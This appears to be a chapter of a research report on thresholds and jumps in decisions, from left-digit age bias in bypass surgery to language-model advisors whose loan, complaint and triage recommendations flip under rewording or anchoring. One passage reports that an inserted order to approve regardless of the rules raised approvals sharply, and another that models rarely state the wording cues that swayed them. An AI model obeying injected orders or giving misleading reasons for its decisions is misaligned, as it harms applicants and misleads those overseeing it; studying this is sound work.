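The risk is 8% at 95 mg and 92% at 105 mg, so a tester who varied the dose in 10 mg steps would see what looks like a jump. In steps of 1 mg, the largest change is about 12 percentage points, and in steps of 0.1 mg it is about 1.2. A true jump stays the same size however small the steps are. Advice about this drug should change very quickly around 100 mg, and the Lipschitz condition allows that if the similarity metric measures distance in risk instead of milligrams.

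A patient who turns 80 is medically almost the same as she was the day before, so doctors have no obvious reason to treat her differently unless a rule depends on her age. *Effect of Named, Accountable GPs on Continuity of Care* concerns one such rule, a policy that gave patients aged 75 and over a named general practitioner. Accurate advice about their entitlements therefore had to change at 75.

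### Regression discontinuity

Researchers can check whether doctors do so by comparing people just either side of a cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. Oldenburg, Moscoe and Bärnighausen (2016), in *Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology*, trace it to educational psychology in 1960. If $Z$ is the fact that determines which side a person is on, $c$ is the cut-off and $Y$ is the outcome, the method estimates

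$$\lim_{z \downarrow c} E[Y \mid Z = z] \;-\; \lim_{z \uparrow c} E[Y \mid Z = z],$$

the average outcome just above the cut-off minus the average just below it.

The main assumption is that the outcome would vary smoothly across the cut-off if no policy changed there. For example, older people may see their doctor more often, but visits should not suddenly increase at 75 without the policy on named doctors. The assumption can fail if people choose which side of the cut-off they are on. Carers who keep their earnings at £204 to protect their allowance may differ from those who earn £205. People cannot choose their age in this way. Researchers therefore check for bunching at the cut-off and for differences between the people on either side.

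Few people are exactly at a cut-off, so researchers usually fit a line to the data on each side and measure the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. Including people further from it makes the estimate less noisy but increases the risk of mistaking a curve for a jump.

A gap alone doesn't show what caused it. Keys and colleagues used this method on mortgages around a credit score of 620, and their dispute with Bubb and Kaufman was about what else changed at that score. When the threshold is a birthday, the researcher has to rule out laws, insurance rules and clinical guidelines that change at that age before blaming the decision maker.

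### Surgery before and after an 80th birthday

Left-digit bias is the tendency to judge a number by its first digit, which is why shops charge $4.99 instead of $5.00. *Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (Olenski, Zimerman and colleagues, 2020) looked for this bias in the treatment of heart attacks. The patients were on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, and entered hospital between 2006 and 2012. Bypass surgery may help them live longer, but it carries short-term risks and requires a long recovery, so doctors may avoid it for patients who seem frail.

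Of the 4,426 patients who arrived in the two weeks before their 80th birthday, 308 (7.0%) had a bypass, compared with 265 (5.3%) of the 5,036 who arrived in the two weeks after it. The groups were similar in other recorded respects, and clinical guidelines did not recommend fewer bypasses from age 80. At the first group's rate, about 85 more patients in the second group would have had the operation.

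Each decision to operate is yes or no, but patients differ in many ways besides age, so the share who have surgery should change gradually with age. The patients just past 80 were on average only two weeks older than those just under 80. Even if the rate fell steadily from 7% at age 80 to zero at 90, two weeks would lower it by about 0.03 percentage points, but the actual drop was 1.7 points. Olenski and colleagues found no similar difference around the 77th, 78th, 79th, 81st, 82nd or 83rd birthdays. This is the best evidence that the change of first digit matters, because a general effect of birthdays would appear at those ages too.

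After adjustment for differences between the groups, 17.7% of the younger patients and 19.8% of the older ones died within 30 days. Emery, in a news report on the study, adds that the gap was similar at 60 days and had faded by one year. The missed operations can't explain all of the 30-day gap. Oldenburg and colleagues describe dividing the change in outcome by the change in treatment to estimate a treatment's effect on people who get it only because of their side of the cut-off. Here that gives 2.1/1.7, or about 1.2 deaths per missed operation, which is impossible. Doctors may have been more cautious with the older group in other ways, or chance or differences between the patients may explain part of the gap.

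The group sizes are another reason for caution. Two periods of equal length should have similar numbers of heart attack patients, but the second had 610 more. Counting the birthday itself in the second period would explain only about half of the difference.

### Where the bias appears and where it doesn't

Shurtz (2022), in *Heuristic thinking in the workplace*, gives a simple model of the bias. Write a patient's age as $10D + r$, where $r$ is the number of years since the last birthday ending in zero. The doctor perceives the age as

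$$10D + (1-\theta)\,r,$$

where $\theta$ runs from 0 for full attention to 1 for complete neglect of everything after the first digit. If $\theta = 0.5$, a patient one month short of 80 seems to be about 75, and a month later seems to be 80. The perceived age jumps by $10\theta$ years at each such birthday.

Shurtz studied visits to family doctors in 11 clinics in the Jerusalem area. When doctors saw unfamiliar patients, they were 4.5 percentage points more likely to order a blood test, urine test or X-ray in the 29 days after the patient reached an age ending in zero than in the 29 days before. They ordered such tests in about 12% of these visits overall. With their regular patients, the change was small and not statistically significant. Doctors may rely more on a round age when they know little else about a patient.

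An unjustified jump can help the people just past the threshold. Shurtz cites Coussens's study of American emergency departments, where patients just past their 40th birthday were 20% more likely to be diagnosed with ischaemic heart disease (too little blood reaching the heart). As a result, doctors missed fewer cases among them. An unjustified jump shows that doctors treated nearly identical patients differently, but it doesn't show which group they treated correctly.

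In cancer care, some of the jump may come from patients refusing treatment. Luo, Ozed-Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Age-Based Left-Digit Bias in the Treatment of Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma*, studied 5,304 Americans with early-stage pancreatic cancer. Of those aged 79, 50.3% received chemotherapy, compared with 45.1% of those aged 80, but recorded refusals also rose from 14% to 18%, which could account for much of the drop. The evidence for a true jump is weaker than for bypass surgery. The drop was 4.7 percentage points and statistically significant in a simple regression discontinuity model, but it was not significant under a method that assumed less about the shape of the trend ($p = 0.09$). The records also gave age only in whole years, so the study could not compare patients who were only weeks apart in age.

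Researchers have also applied regression discontinuity to other diagnoses, including stroke in *Effect of age-based left-digit bias on stroke diagnosis*. The bias does not appear in every medical decision. In *Left-digit bias in out-hospital cardiac arrest*, Suzuki, Mizuno and colleagues (2024) studied 384,200 cardiac arrests witnessed by family members in Japan and found no jump at ages 60, 70, 80 or 90 in resuscitation by relatives, paramedics or doctors. One explanation they offer is that a cardiac arrest, unlike a decision about surgery, leaves little time to weigh alternatives.

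### Treatment thresholds in hospital records

Doctors' thresholds also leave traces in data about who lives and dies. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, searched for those traces with generalized additive models, which estimate a patient's chance of death $p$ as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(\text{age}) + f_2(\text{creatinine}) + \dots$$

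Each fact has its own curve, so a researcher can plot it and look for odd shapes. Lengerich and colleagues built the curves from decision trees, which can represent sudden jumps. To test a suspected jump, they replaced it with a sloping line and measured how much worse the model fitted the recorded deaths.

They used records of pneumonia patients from 78 American hospitals in 1987–88, and three sets of intensive-care records from one hospital, spanning about three decades. The largest set covered 76,540 hospital stays. The table shows some of the shapes they found after adjusting for the other recorded facts. Urea and creatinine are waste products that build up when the kidneys fail.

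| Fact | Records | Estimated risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | Pneumonia | Rises suddenly as pressure falls below 80 mmHg |
| Blood urea nitrogen | Pneumonia | Climbs quickly from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then levels off until 80 |
| Creatinine | Latest intensive-care set | Highest at 3–5 mg/dL, then falls sharply |
| Sodium | All three intensive-care sets | Lower above 155 mEq/L than at 145 |
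| Age | All three intensive-care sets | Jumps at 80; earlier jumps at 50, 55 and 60 have smoothed out |

Treatment probably explains why patients with extremely high sodium have a lower death risk than those with slightly high sodium, since without treatment they would presumably be in more danger. In the latest records, doctors gave more water and electrolytes at the sodium levels where the risk fell, and their use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6 mg/dL. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) reports a similar pattern in the oldest intensive-care dataset, where risk rises with blood pressure but drops slightly at 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors begin more aggressive treatment at those levels.

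The round numbers are also a clue that a jump comes from a doctor's rule, since doctors have reason to choose round cutoffs. A biological change has no reason to fall on a round number in American units, because whether a number is round depends on the unit. A creatinine level of 3.5 mg/dL, for example, is about 309 in the micromoles per litre that British laboratories use.

These explanations are plausible but unproven. Few patients have extreme readings, which can create false jumps in the curves. Lengerich and colleagues did, however, refit their models on resampled data to flag where the curves were uncertain. They say that establishing the cause would take prospective studies, which follow patients forward from the time of treatment.

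### How a model mistakes treatment for biology

Suppose the untreated risk of death is 4% for each unit of some blood marker, and a treatment halves that risk. Doctors treat everyone with a level of 5 or above and nobody below.

| Marker level | Risk without treatment | Risk in the records | Lives that treatment saves per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 19.6% | 19.6% | 9.8 |
| 5.0 | 20% | 10% | 10 |
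| 8.0 | 32% | 16% | 16 |

A model that learns to predict death from these records will correctly predict that patients at 4.9 die more often than patients at 8. It would be a mistake to read that prediction as the danger a patient faces without treatment. If the hospital then reserved treatment for patients with the highest predicted risk, it could end up treating those at 4.9 instead of those at 8. For every 100 patients in each group, about 10 more would survive at 4.9 and 16 more would die at 8.

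Checking the model against more records from the same hospital wouldn't reveal the problem, because doctors there treated those patients the same way. Lengerich and colleagues warn that any accurate model of their intensive-care data has learned that severe sodium excess is less dangerous than moderate excess. In the pneumonia records, a history of asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, and a history of chest pain with more than 30% lower odds, probably because these patients got more aggressive care. A language model could pick up the same error from case reports, which also describe outcomes after treatment.

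Smoothing the model's curve would remove the jump without correcting the error. A curve that sloped from 19.6% at a level of 4.9 down to 16% at 8 would still fall where the untreated risk rises. Correcting the error requires estimating what would happen to each patient with and without the treatment, which takes evidence about the treatment's effect as well as records of deaths.

### A list of justified jumps

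Before a test, the tester should list the jumps that the domain justifies, with a source for each. Only jumps missing from the list should count as faults. The list has to come first because it is easy to think of a reason for a jump after seeing it. Each entry should also state which advice it applies to and how long it holds.

| Fact and point | What changes there | Is a jump in the advice justified? |
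|---|---|---|
| Carer's earnings, £204 a week | Under the 2026–27 benefit rules, the carer loses the whole allowance | Yes, for advice about earnings, until the rules change |
| Credit score, 620 | Fannie Mae's software required this minimum until November 2025 | Not on the basis of that rule, for new applications |
| Creatinine, 3.5 mg/dL | Two standard scores of how ill a patient is, APACHE II and SOFA, have a cut-off here | Yes, for calculating the scores; no, for judging the patient's danger |
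| Age 80, bypass surgery | Guidelines did not recommend fewer operations | No |

The text of the law, contract or benefit rule shows whether consequences jump at a threshold. Showing that risk jumps requires a measured risk curve and evidence that treatment didn't create the jump. A published medical cut-point is not enough. According to *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?*, such cut-points often just mark the middle of the group of patients studied.

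Suppose risk rises in a straight line and patients are spread evenly across the range studied. Wherever a researcher divides them, the average risks of the two groups differ by half the total rise. But if a share $s$ of the patients is below the cut-point, the statistical noise in that difference is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, which is smallest at $s = 0.5$. The most significant cut-point is therefore in the middle, although the risk doesn't jump anywhere. A study of patients with readings from 100 to 160 would tend to find a threshold at 130, and one with readings from 120 to 180 would tend to find it at 150.

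Clinical guidelines are harder to classify. If an insurer pays for a drug only above a certain reading, the consequences jump there, and the advisor should tell the patient. If a guideline recommends treatment from that reading, the advisor can report the recommendation but should also explain that a patient just below it has almost the same risk as one just above. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* (2026), on AI in women's reproductive health, would require anyone setting a threshold for action to specify what happens on each side, how many errors of each kind are acceptable and whether the action is reversible. It cites a trial in which starting chemotherapy earlier, because a blood marker for ovarian cancer had risen, did not help patients live longer.

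An advisor can also fail by missing a jump that is on the list. If it gives the same advice about an extra hour's work to a carer on £190 a week and a carer on £200, the advice looks stable, but one of them would lose money by following it.

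## Recommendations that change when only the wording changes

A carer who asks about working an extra hour should get the same advice whether she writes "I earn £200 a week" or "I make £200 a week". Models sometimes respond to differences like that, though often the score behind the recommendation changes only slightly. A small change in the score can alter the recommendation only if the applicant is close to the threshold, where it can turn a refusal into an approval.

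### How many recommendations a rewording flips

Suppose an advisor approves every case with a positive margin, and a rewording changes each margin by some amount $\delta$. If $\delta$ is +0.02, only cases with margins between −0.02 and 0 flip, from refusal to approval. If $\delta$ is −0.02, only cases with margins between 0 and 0.02 flip, from approval to refusal. Either way, the cases that flip lie in a strip beside the threshold, and the strip is as wide as the shift. Let $f$ be the density of the margins, meaning the share of cases per unit of margin. The strip then contains a share of about $f(0) \times |\delta|$, and averaging over shifts of different sizes gives

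$$\text{share of flips} \approx f(0)\cdot E|\delta|.$$

This works if the density is roughly constant across the strip. $E|\delta|$ must also be the average for cases near the threshold, since a rewording may move their scores more or less than it moves others. The advisor must also always give the more probable answer, because sampling answers at random would cause additional flips.

In the running example, the loan advisor's score rises evenly from 0.11 at a credit score of 600 to 0.91 at 640. If 1,000 applicants are spread evenly over that range, then $f(0) = 1/0.8 = 1.25$. Suppose a rewording raises half of the advisor's scores by 0.02 and lowers the other half by 0.02. It flips 1.25 × 0.02 = 2.5% of the recommendations, or 25 applicants, all among the 50 within one credit-score point of the threshold. If the 1,000 applicants are instead spread evenly from 500 to 740, only about four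 flip because fewer are near the threshold, even though the advisor is just as sensitive to wording.

Upward shifts turn refusals into approvals and downward shifts do the reverse, so they offset each other in the approval rate, which changes by about $f(0)\cdot E[\delta]$, without the absolute value. In the example this change is zero, so the lender approves as many people as before, although 25 applicants get a different answer. If 60% of the shifts were upward, the approval rate would rise by only 0.5 percentage points, and 2.5% of the recommendations would still flip. A tester who compares approval rates can therefore miss nearly all of the flips.

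### Steady averages and unsteady answers

Concern about how wording affects language models began with accuracy on benchmarks. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as separators and capital letters. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points, though the median spread across models and tasks was 7.5 points.

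Average accuracy is much steadier in recent models, but individual answers still change. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of nonsense words in front of questions from four benchmarks. They asked each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, using ten different blocks of nonsense. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any benchmark.

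GPT-4.1 shows the contrast most clearly. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, its average accuracy was unchanged to one decimal place. But its accuracy on a typical question moved by 4.3 points, up or down, and on the worst-affected tenth of questions it fell by 19.7 points. Random drawing doesn't explain these figures, because Zhang and colleagues had already subtracted the noise floor from random drawing. They estimated it by splitting runs without the nonsense into two halves and measuring how much the halves differed.

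If flips come from cases near a threshold, a model's uncertainty about a question should predict how much the nonsense changes its answer, but not in which direction. Zhang and colleagues found a weak version of this pattern. Adding the nonsense tended to change a model's answers more on questions it had sometimes got right and sometimes wrong without it. The rank correlation was 0.21 when uncertainty and change were measured in separate runs. Uncertainty barely predicted whether accuracy would rise or fall. The affected questions also differed from model to model, so nobody could have identified them just by reading them.

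In the main tests, the models did little or no reasoning before answering. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut the typical change on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 points to 1.3. A little reasoning also made GPT-5.4 much steadier, but raising its reasoning effort from medium to high did not reduce the losses on its worst-affected questions.

These were exam questions with right answers. A person who asks for advice usually has no right answer to check it against, so she can't tell whether her wording made the advice better or worse.

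### One complaint in 36 styles

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about consequential decisions. Priest took complaints that American consumers had filed with a federal regulator about banks and other financial firms, and had two models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, rewrite each one in 36 styles. The styles combined two ages, three kinds of neighbourhood, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. The instructions required each rewrite to keep every fact.

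For each version, three systems then chose between no action, a correction without payment, and money. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each judged its own rewrites and gave a single answer. Jev, the decision model from the first section that returns probabilities instead of text, judged both sets of rewrites. Priest developed the analysis on 2,000 complaints and registered the main hypotheses before testing them once on 1,000 new complaints.

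On average, writing style made little difference to the remedies. Versions in the style of older, college-educated or better-off writers got slightly more generous remedies, but no difference in the rate of monetary awards exceeded 0.5 percentage points. Even so, two versions of the same complaint got different monetary decisions 3.8% of the time from GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% from GPT-5-mini and 2.6% to 3.3% from Jev.

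Those percentages look small partly because awards are rare. GPT-4o-mini awarded money to 8.6% of the versions. Each disagreement involves one version that wins money and one that doesn't, so when one version wins, another version of the same complaint loses 22% of the time (half of 3.8%, divided by 8.6%). GPT-5-mini awarded money to 11.4% of the versions, and the same calculation gives 28%. A consumer who rewords a winning complaint could therefore lose the money about a quarter of the time.

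Some of this disagreement occurs even when the wording stays the same. When Jev judged an identical text twice, its preferred remedy changed in 2.5% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini's remedy changed in 2.8% when Priest repeated the test on another day. These rates can't simply be subtracted from the disagreement rates, because they include switches between the two remedies without money. Jev's probabilities allow a cleaner comparison. The average total variation distance was 0.021 between two judgments of the same text, 0.091 between two rewrites in the same style, and 0.092 between rewrites in different styles. Rewording therefore changed the probabilities much more than repeating the same text did, but it hardly mattered whether the new wording imitated a different kind of person.

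A breakdown of the variation in Jev's probability of awarding money leads to the same conclusion. Consistent effects of style explained 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint, while differences between the models that wrote the rewrites explained 47%. Another 39% came mostly from the particular paraphrase, and the order of the answer options and random noise together made up 12%.

Some rewrites could have changed the facts by accident, which would make some of the disagreements legitimate. Two other models checked a sample for material changes. One flagged 3.3% of the rewrites and the other flagged 11.7%, but they seldom flagged the same ones, so neither figure is very reliable. When Priest excluded every flagged rewrite, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate in the sample fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%.

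A system could also have small style effects because the complaint barely affects its output. As a positive control, Priest changed the facts in 200 complaints. One edit added a documented bank error with a financial loss, and another recast the problem as the customer's own mistake. The difference in results between these two edits was 49 times the largest average style effect for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini.

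The ratios are high partly because shifts in opposite directions cancel out when style effects are averaged. Counting individual decisions gives a smaller ratio. Switching between the two edits changed at least 91.5% of GPT-4o-mini's monetary decisions, about 24 times the 3.8% that changed with style. This smaller ratio is still strong evidence that the model responds mainly to the facts.

Style can have larger average effects in other settings. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of loan applications that differed in one respect. A formal tone raised approval rates by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points in two versions of Google's Gemma 3, and signs of good English raised them by 3.5 and 4.8. The models seldom mentioned either as a reason. In one pair, a sentence about religion changed the decision of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The model described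 the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it in the other. So the stated reasons won't reliably reveal a flip. The test looks for an imbalance between flips toward approval and flips toward rejection, so it would miss wording that helps and hurts equally often.

### Smoother scores and the same disagreements

Priest found that Jev's graded scores were more stable than single answers. One measure of instability is the share of variation due to particular combinations of complaint and style, rather than to either alone. On the rewrites by GPT-4o-mini, this share was 0.20 for Jev's most probable remedy and 0.06 for a graded score calculated from the probabilities.

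To decide whether a consumer gets a remedy, someone has to set a probability threshold above which the bank pays. The comparison is fair only if each system awards money equally often, because a system that never awards money makes the same decision about money on every rewrite. Priest therefore set Jev's threshold so that Jev made as many awards as GPT-4o-mini on the same rewrites.

| How the system decides | Versions awarded money | Pairs of versions with different monetary decisions |
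|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's single answer | 8.6% | 3.8% |
| Jev's most probable remedy | 6.6% | 2.5% |
| Jev's probability of money, with a matched threshold | 8.6% | 3.3% |
| The same probability, averaged over six orders of the options | 8.6% | 3.2% |

With awards matched, Jev disagreed with itself only 0.45 percentage points less often than GPT-4o-mini, and the uncertainty interval for that difference includes zero. Jev's disagreement rate was lower when its most probable remedy was used, but it also made fewer awards that way. On the other set of rewrites, Jev did much better than GPT-5-mini, by 2.6% to 6.3%, but the two are different models. Graded output alone is unlikely to explain the gap with GPT-5-mini, since Jev's advantage over GPT-4o-mini was so small.

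Under the flip-share formula, a score can become smoother without reducing the share of decisions that flip. Suppose the loan advisor compresses its scores into half the range, from 0.305 to 0.705 instead of 0.11 to 0.91, but keeps the threshold at the same credit score. A rewording that moved the score by 0.02 now moves it by 0.01, so the score looks twice as stable. But the density of applicants around the threshold also doubles, raising $f(0)$ from 1.25 to 2.5, so the share of flips is still 2.5%. That share falls only if the shifts shrink relative to the differences between applicants' scores, which is one aim of training for local consistency.

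### What standardising and averaging fixed

One remedy for decisions that depend on writing style is to remove the style first. Priest had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every version of 500 complaints in one plain, polite style before deciding. This reduced the model's average education gap by 94% and its gap between high and low social status by 87%, while keeping nearly all of its sensitivity to the facts. A rerun on 100 complaints was too small to confirm the reductions.

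The same standardisation reversed Jev's slight preference for versions in the style of older and college-educated writers. Afterwards, Jev favoured the younger and less educated styles by almost as much. A standardising step therefore needs the same audit as the system that makes the decision. Priest also warns that standardisation makes complaints less emotional, although distress can be a sign that a customer is vulnerable and needs more help.

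Standardising complaints did not make individual decisions detectably more stable for either system, probably because a standardised complaint is itself a new paraphrase. Two differently worded versions of a complaint are both plain and polite after standardisation, but their wording still differs.

Averaging helped a little. Priest rewrote each version in three standard styles (plain, formal and simple) and decided each one separately. The average difference between the outcomes for two versions fell by 18% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for Jev. But taking a majority vote of the three decisions reduced disagreement about money only from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev.

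If the three rewrites had moved the score independently, averaging over them would have reduced the typical shift by about 42%, since $1 - 1/\sqrt{3} = 0.42$, and the formula implies a similar fall in flips. In fact, the typical shift fell by 12% and flips fell by 17%. Presumably the rewrites were far from independent because they all started from the same version, so whatever had moved the score in that version often survived in all three. If so, averaging over more rewrites of the same text would also have limited value.

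### A friend's opinion and an urgent symptom

Additions to a case can affect advice as much as its wording. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a comment from a friend or relative would change the medical advice given by ChatGPT Health, a service OpenAI launched in January 2026 to answer the public's health questions. The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with and without test results, and asked ChatGPT Health how urgently the patient needed care. It could answer that the patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

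Each of the 60 descriptions had 16 versions, which produced 960 responses. The versions covered every combination of four factors: the patient's race, the patient's sex, an obstacle to getting care such as a lack of transport, and a misleading comment. A typical comment was "My friend said it's nothing serious", though some raised a false alarm instead. Because every combination appeared equally often, the effect of the comments can be separated from the effects of race, sex and obstacles.

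Three physicians had judged half of the descriptions to be clear, with one right answer. The other half were edge cases, where two neighbouring answers were both reasonable, most often seeing a doctor within 48 hours and going to the emergency department.

In the edge cases, the recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses without a comment (3.3%) and in 32 of 240 with one (13.3%), so shifts were four times as common with a comment. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), which is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. The odds ratio calculated directly from the totals is 4.5. The reported one is higher because it comes from a statistical model that compares responses within each scenario, and some scenarios are much more prone to shifts than others.

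Of all 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more, so the comments did not consistently lead to less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that occurred with a comment, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians considered acceptable. Those 30 patients were therefore near a point where either answer was defensible, like an applicant at a lender's break-even point.

The formula predicts an effect in edge cases. Where two answers are both reasonable, the model's margin between them is probably small, so a slight push can change the answer. In a clear case the push has to be much larger. The experiment doesn't quite establish that contrast, because it counted all shifts in the edge cases but only recommendations that were not urgent enough in the clear cases. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports 20 of these in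 112 responses without a comment and 15 in 112 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Shifts towards more urgent care would not add to that count.

The answer format matters too. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that patients don't normally ask for one of four letters. They tested six other models on the same 60 descriptions without the comments. On the four clear emergencies, the models' advice was not urgent enough in 17% of responses to the original prompt. The rate was 50% when the models replied in ordinary prose and two of the six sorted all the replies into the four categories.

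But all of those apparent errors in free-text answers were advice to get care the same day. The scale has no same-day category, so the models sorting the answers had to choose between "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now", and they chose the first. The scale created a threshold in advice that varied by degrees. In a separate test on one asthma case, requiring a letter made the advice look worse instead. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department in 25 attempts when it had to give a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in free text. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test how a friend's comment affects free-text advice, so that effect could be larger or smaller than with letters.

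### Earlier scores and a cut-off of 4.0

A number can influence a decision in the same way as a friend's comment. Companies increasingly use language models as judges that score work and accept it if the score is high enough. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with acceptance at 4.0. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which was a random number below 4.0.

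Six models gave lower scores and accepted fewer texts when they saw this information. The last column of the table shows the fall in acceptance divided by the fall in the average score.

| Model | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) | Acceptance lost per point of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 | 35 |
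| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 | 38 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 | 80 |

Gemma's average score fell by less than a third as much as Llama's, yet its acceptance rate fell by almost twice as much. The formula for changes in averages, $f(0)\cdot E[\delta]$, suggests that Gemma gave more of its scores near 4.0. The last column gives a rough estimate of that density as a percentage. The estimate is rough because judges tend to favour certain scores, so the density is unlikely to be smooth around the cut-off. For the other two models, both from the Llama family, the change in acceptance was indistinguishable from zero.

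These shifts, unlike those in Priest's study, mostly went in one direction, so they did not cancel out. At least for GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, the presence of an earlier score mattered more than its size. The model gave the score digit "5" a probability of 93% without the added information and the digit "4" a probability of almost 100% with it, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9.

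It is debatable whether the models were wrong to respond to the earlier scores, which were random but which the prompt presented as genuine. A sensible human marker might also take a colleague's low mark as weak evidence about the quality of a text. The effect is harder to defend when this kind of information causes errors on cases the model would otherwise get right. When Kapetanovic and colleagues attached wrong labels to 219 commercial messages whose correct labels people had checked, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

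Telling the model to ignore the earlier judgment prevented the loss of accuracy on those messages. But the same warning didn't help when GPT-4.1 scored a summary. The score fell by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. The surest protection is to leave out earlier scores that the judge doesn't need.

### Hardship stories and written rules

One large study found that irrelevant emotional stories had almost no effect on decisions. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) gave eight models nine cases about student appeals, loans and emergency care, with explicit rules for deciding each one. They added either an emotional story or a neutral passage of similar length, for example about the weather. The rate of favourable decisions was 0.1 percentage points lower with the emotional stories (95% interval −1.7 to +1.4). Removing the instruction to ignore the stories made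 little difference.

The models did respond when Chun and Elkins changed a decisive fact, giving the right new decision 82% of the time overall and at least 97% of the time in the financial and medical cases.

This result can be reconciled with the others because it is an average, and most of the averages in the studies by Priest and by Zhang and colleagues also barely moved. In Chun and Elkins's study, individual decisions differed in 2.9% of matched pairs, within the range Priest found for pairs of styles. The flips went in both directions almost equally often. Chun and Elkins attribute them to random sampling, since they ran the models at a temperature of 0.7. Comparing the 2.9% with the flip rate for repeated identical prompts would show whether the stories caused any of the flips.

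The cases were also much further from the model's threshold than they look. In one, the rule required a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant had 672. Eight points is a small gap between two borrowers, but the model only had to compare two numbers, so it was presumably almost certain of the answer. If nearly every case has a score close to 0 or 1, then $f(0)$ is close to zero and a modest shift changes almost no recommendations. Priest's systems, by contrast, had to judge whether a bank had made an error that deserved compensation. Ramaswamy and colleagues found their effect in cases where physicians accepted two answers, and Kapetanovic and colleagues chose texts likely to score between 3 and 5, on both sides of the cut-off.

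A model that resists emotional stories may still be swayed by other irrelevant text. A story about hardship contains no information about whether 672 is more than 680, whereas an earlier score or a friend's reassurance is an opinion on the question the model has to answer. A direct order has an even stronger effect. When Chun and Elkins inserted an instruction to approve regardless of the rules, approvals rose from 34% to 85%, although one of the eight models was barely affected.

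If distance from the threshold explains the result, emotional stories should have more influence where the rules leave room for judgment. Chun and Elkins tried three such cases. The average shift towards approval was 2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to +7.1. The emotional story had its largest effect in an academic case that depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress". It raised approvals by 8.2 points, but the interval runs from −1.5 to +17.9, so the true effect could be zero or about twice as large.

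## How model recommendations respond to graded changes in the facts

An advisor should respond to the facts that matter, and by the right amount, as well as ignore hardship stories. Chun and Elkins found that models usually changed a decision when a decisive fact changed, but one large change can't show whether the response is proportionate. Testing this requires varying one relevant fact in small steps, holding everything else fixed, and recording how often the advisor gives each recommendation. Plotting those frequencies against the fact's value gives a *response curve*.

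### Slope and crossing point

Researchers often summarise a response curve by fitting a logistic function,

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sigma\big(a(x-\tau)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x$ is the fact that varies. The crossing point $\tau$ is the value of $x$ at which yes and no are equally likely. The slope $a$ measures how sharply the advisor separates the cases on either side. The curve is steepest at $\tau$, where the probability rises by $a/4$ per unit of $x$, and it takes about $4.4/a$ units to climb from 10% to 90%. Under the 40-point metric in the loan example, the approval probability may rise by at most 0.025 per point of credit score, so $a$ can be at most 0.1.

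The table gives invented approval rates for three shapes.

| Credit score | Gradual ($a = 0.1$, $\tau = 620$) | Step ($a = 10$, $\tau = 619.5$) | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12% | 0% | 30% |
| 610 | 27% | 0% | 30% |
| 619 | 48% | 1% | 30% |
| 620 | 50% | 99% | 30% |
| 630 | 73% | 100% | 30% |
| 640 | 88% | 100% | 30% |

A flat curve has no useful crossing point. If $x$ is the number of points above 620 and the exponent is $b + ax$, the crossing point is $\tau = -b/a$. An approval rate of 30% everywhere means $b$ is about −0.85. A measured slope of +0.001, which could easily be noise, would put the crossing point 850 points above 620, and −0.001 would put it 850 points below.

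A gradual change in the average approval rate is weak evidence that the advice to any one applicant changes gradually. Suppose 40 applicants differ in income and debts, and the advisor has a hard cut-off for each of them, one at every credit score from 601 to 640. Each applicant goes from rejected to approved at a single score, but the average approval rate rises evenly by 2.5 percentage points per point of credit score.

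### The sign of the evidence and its size

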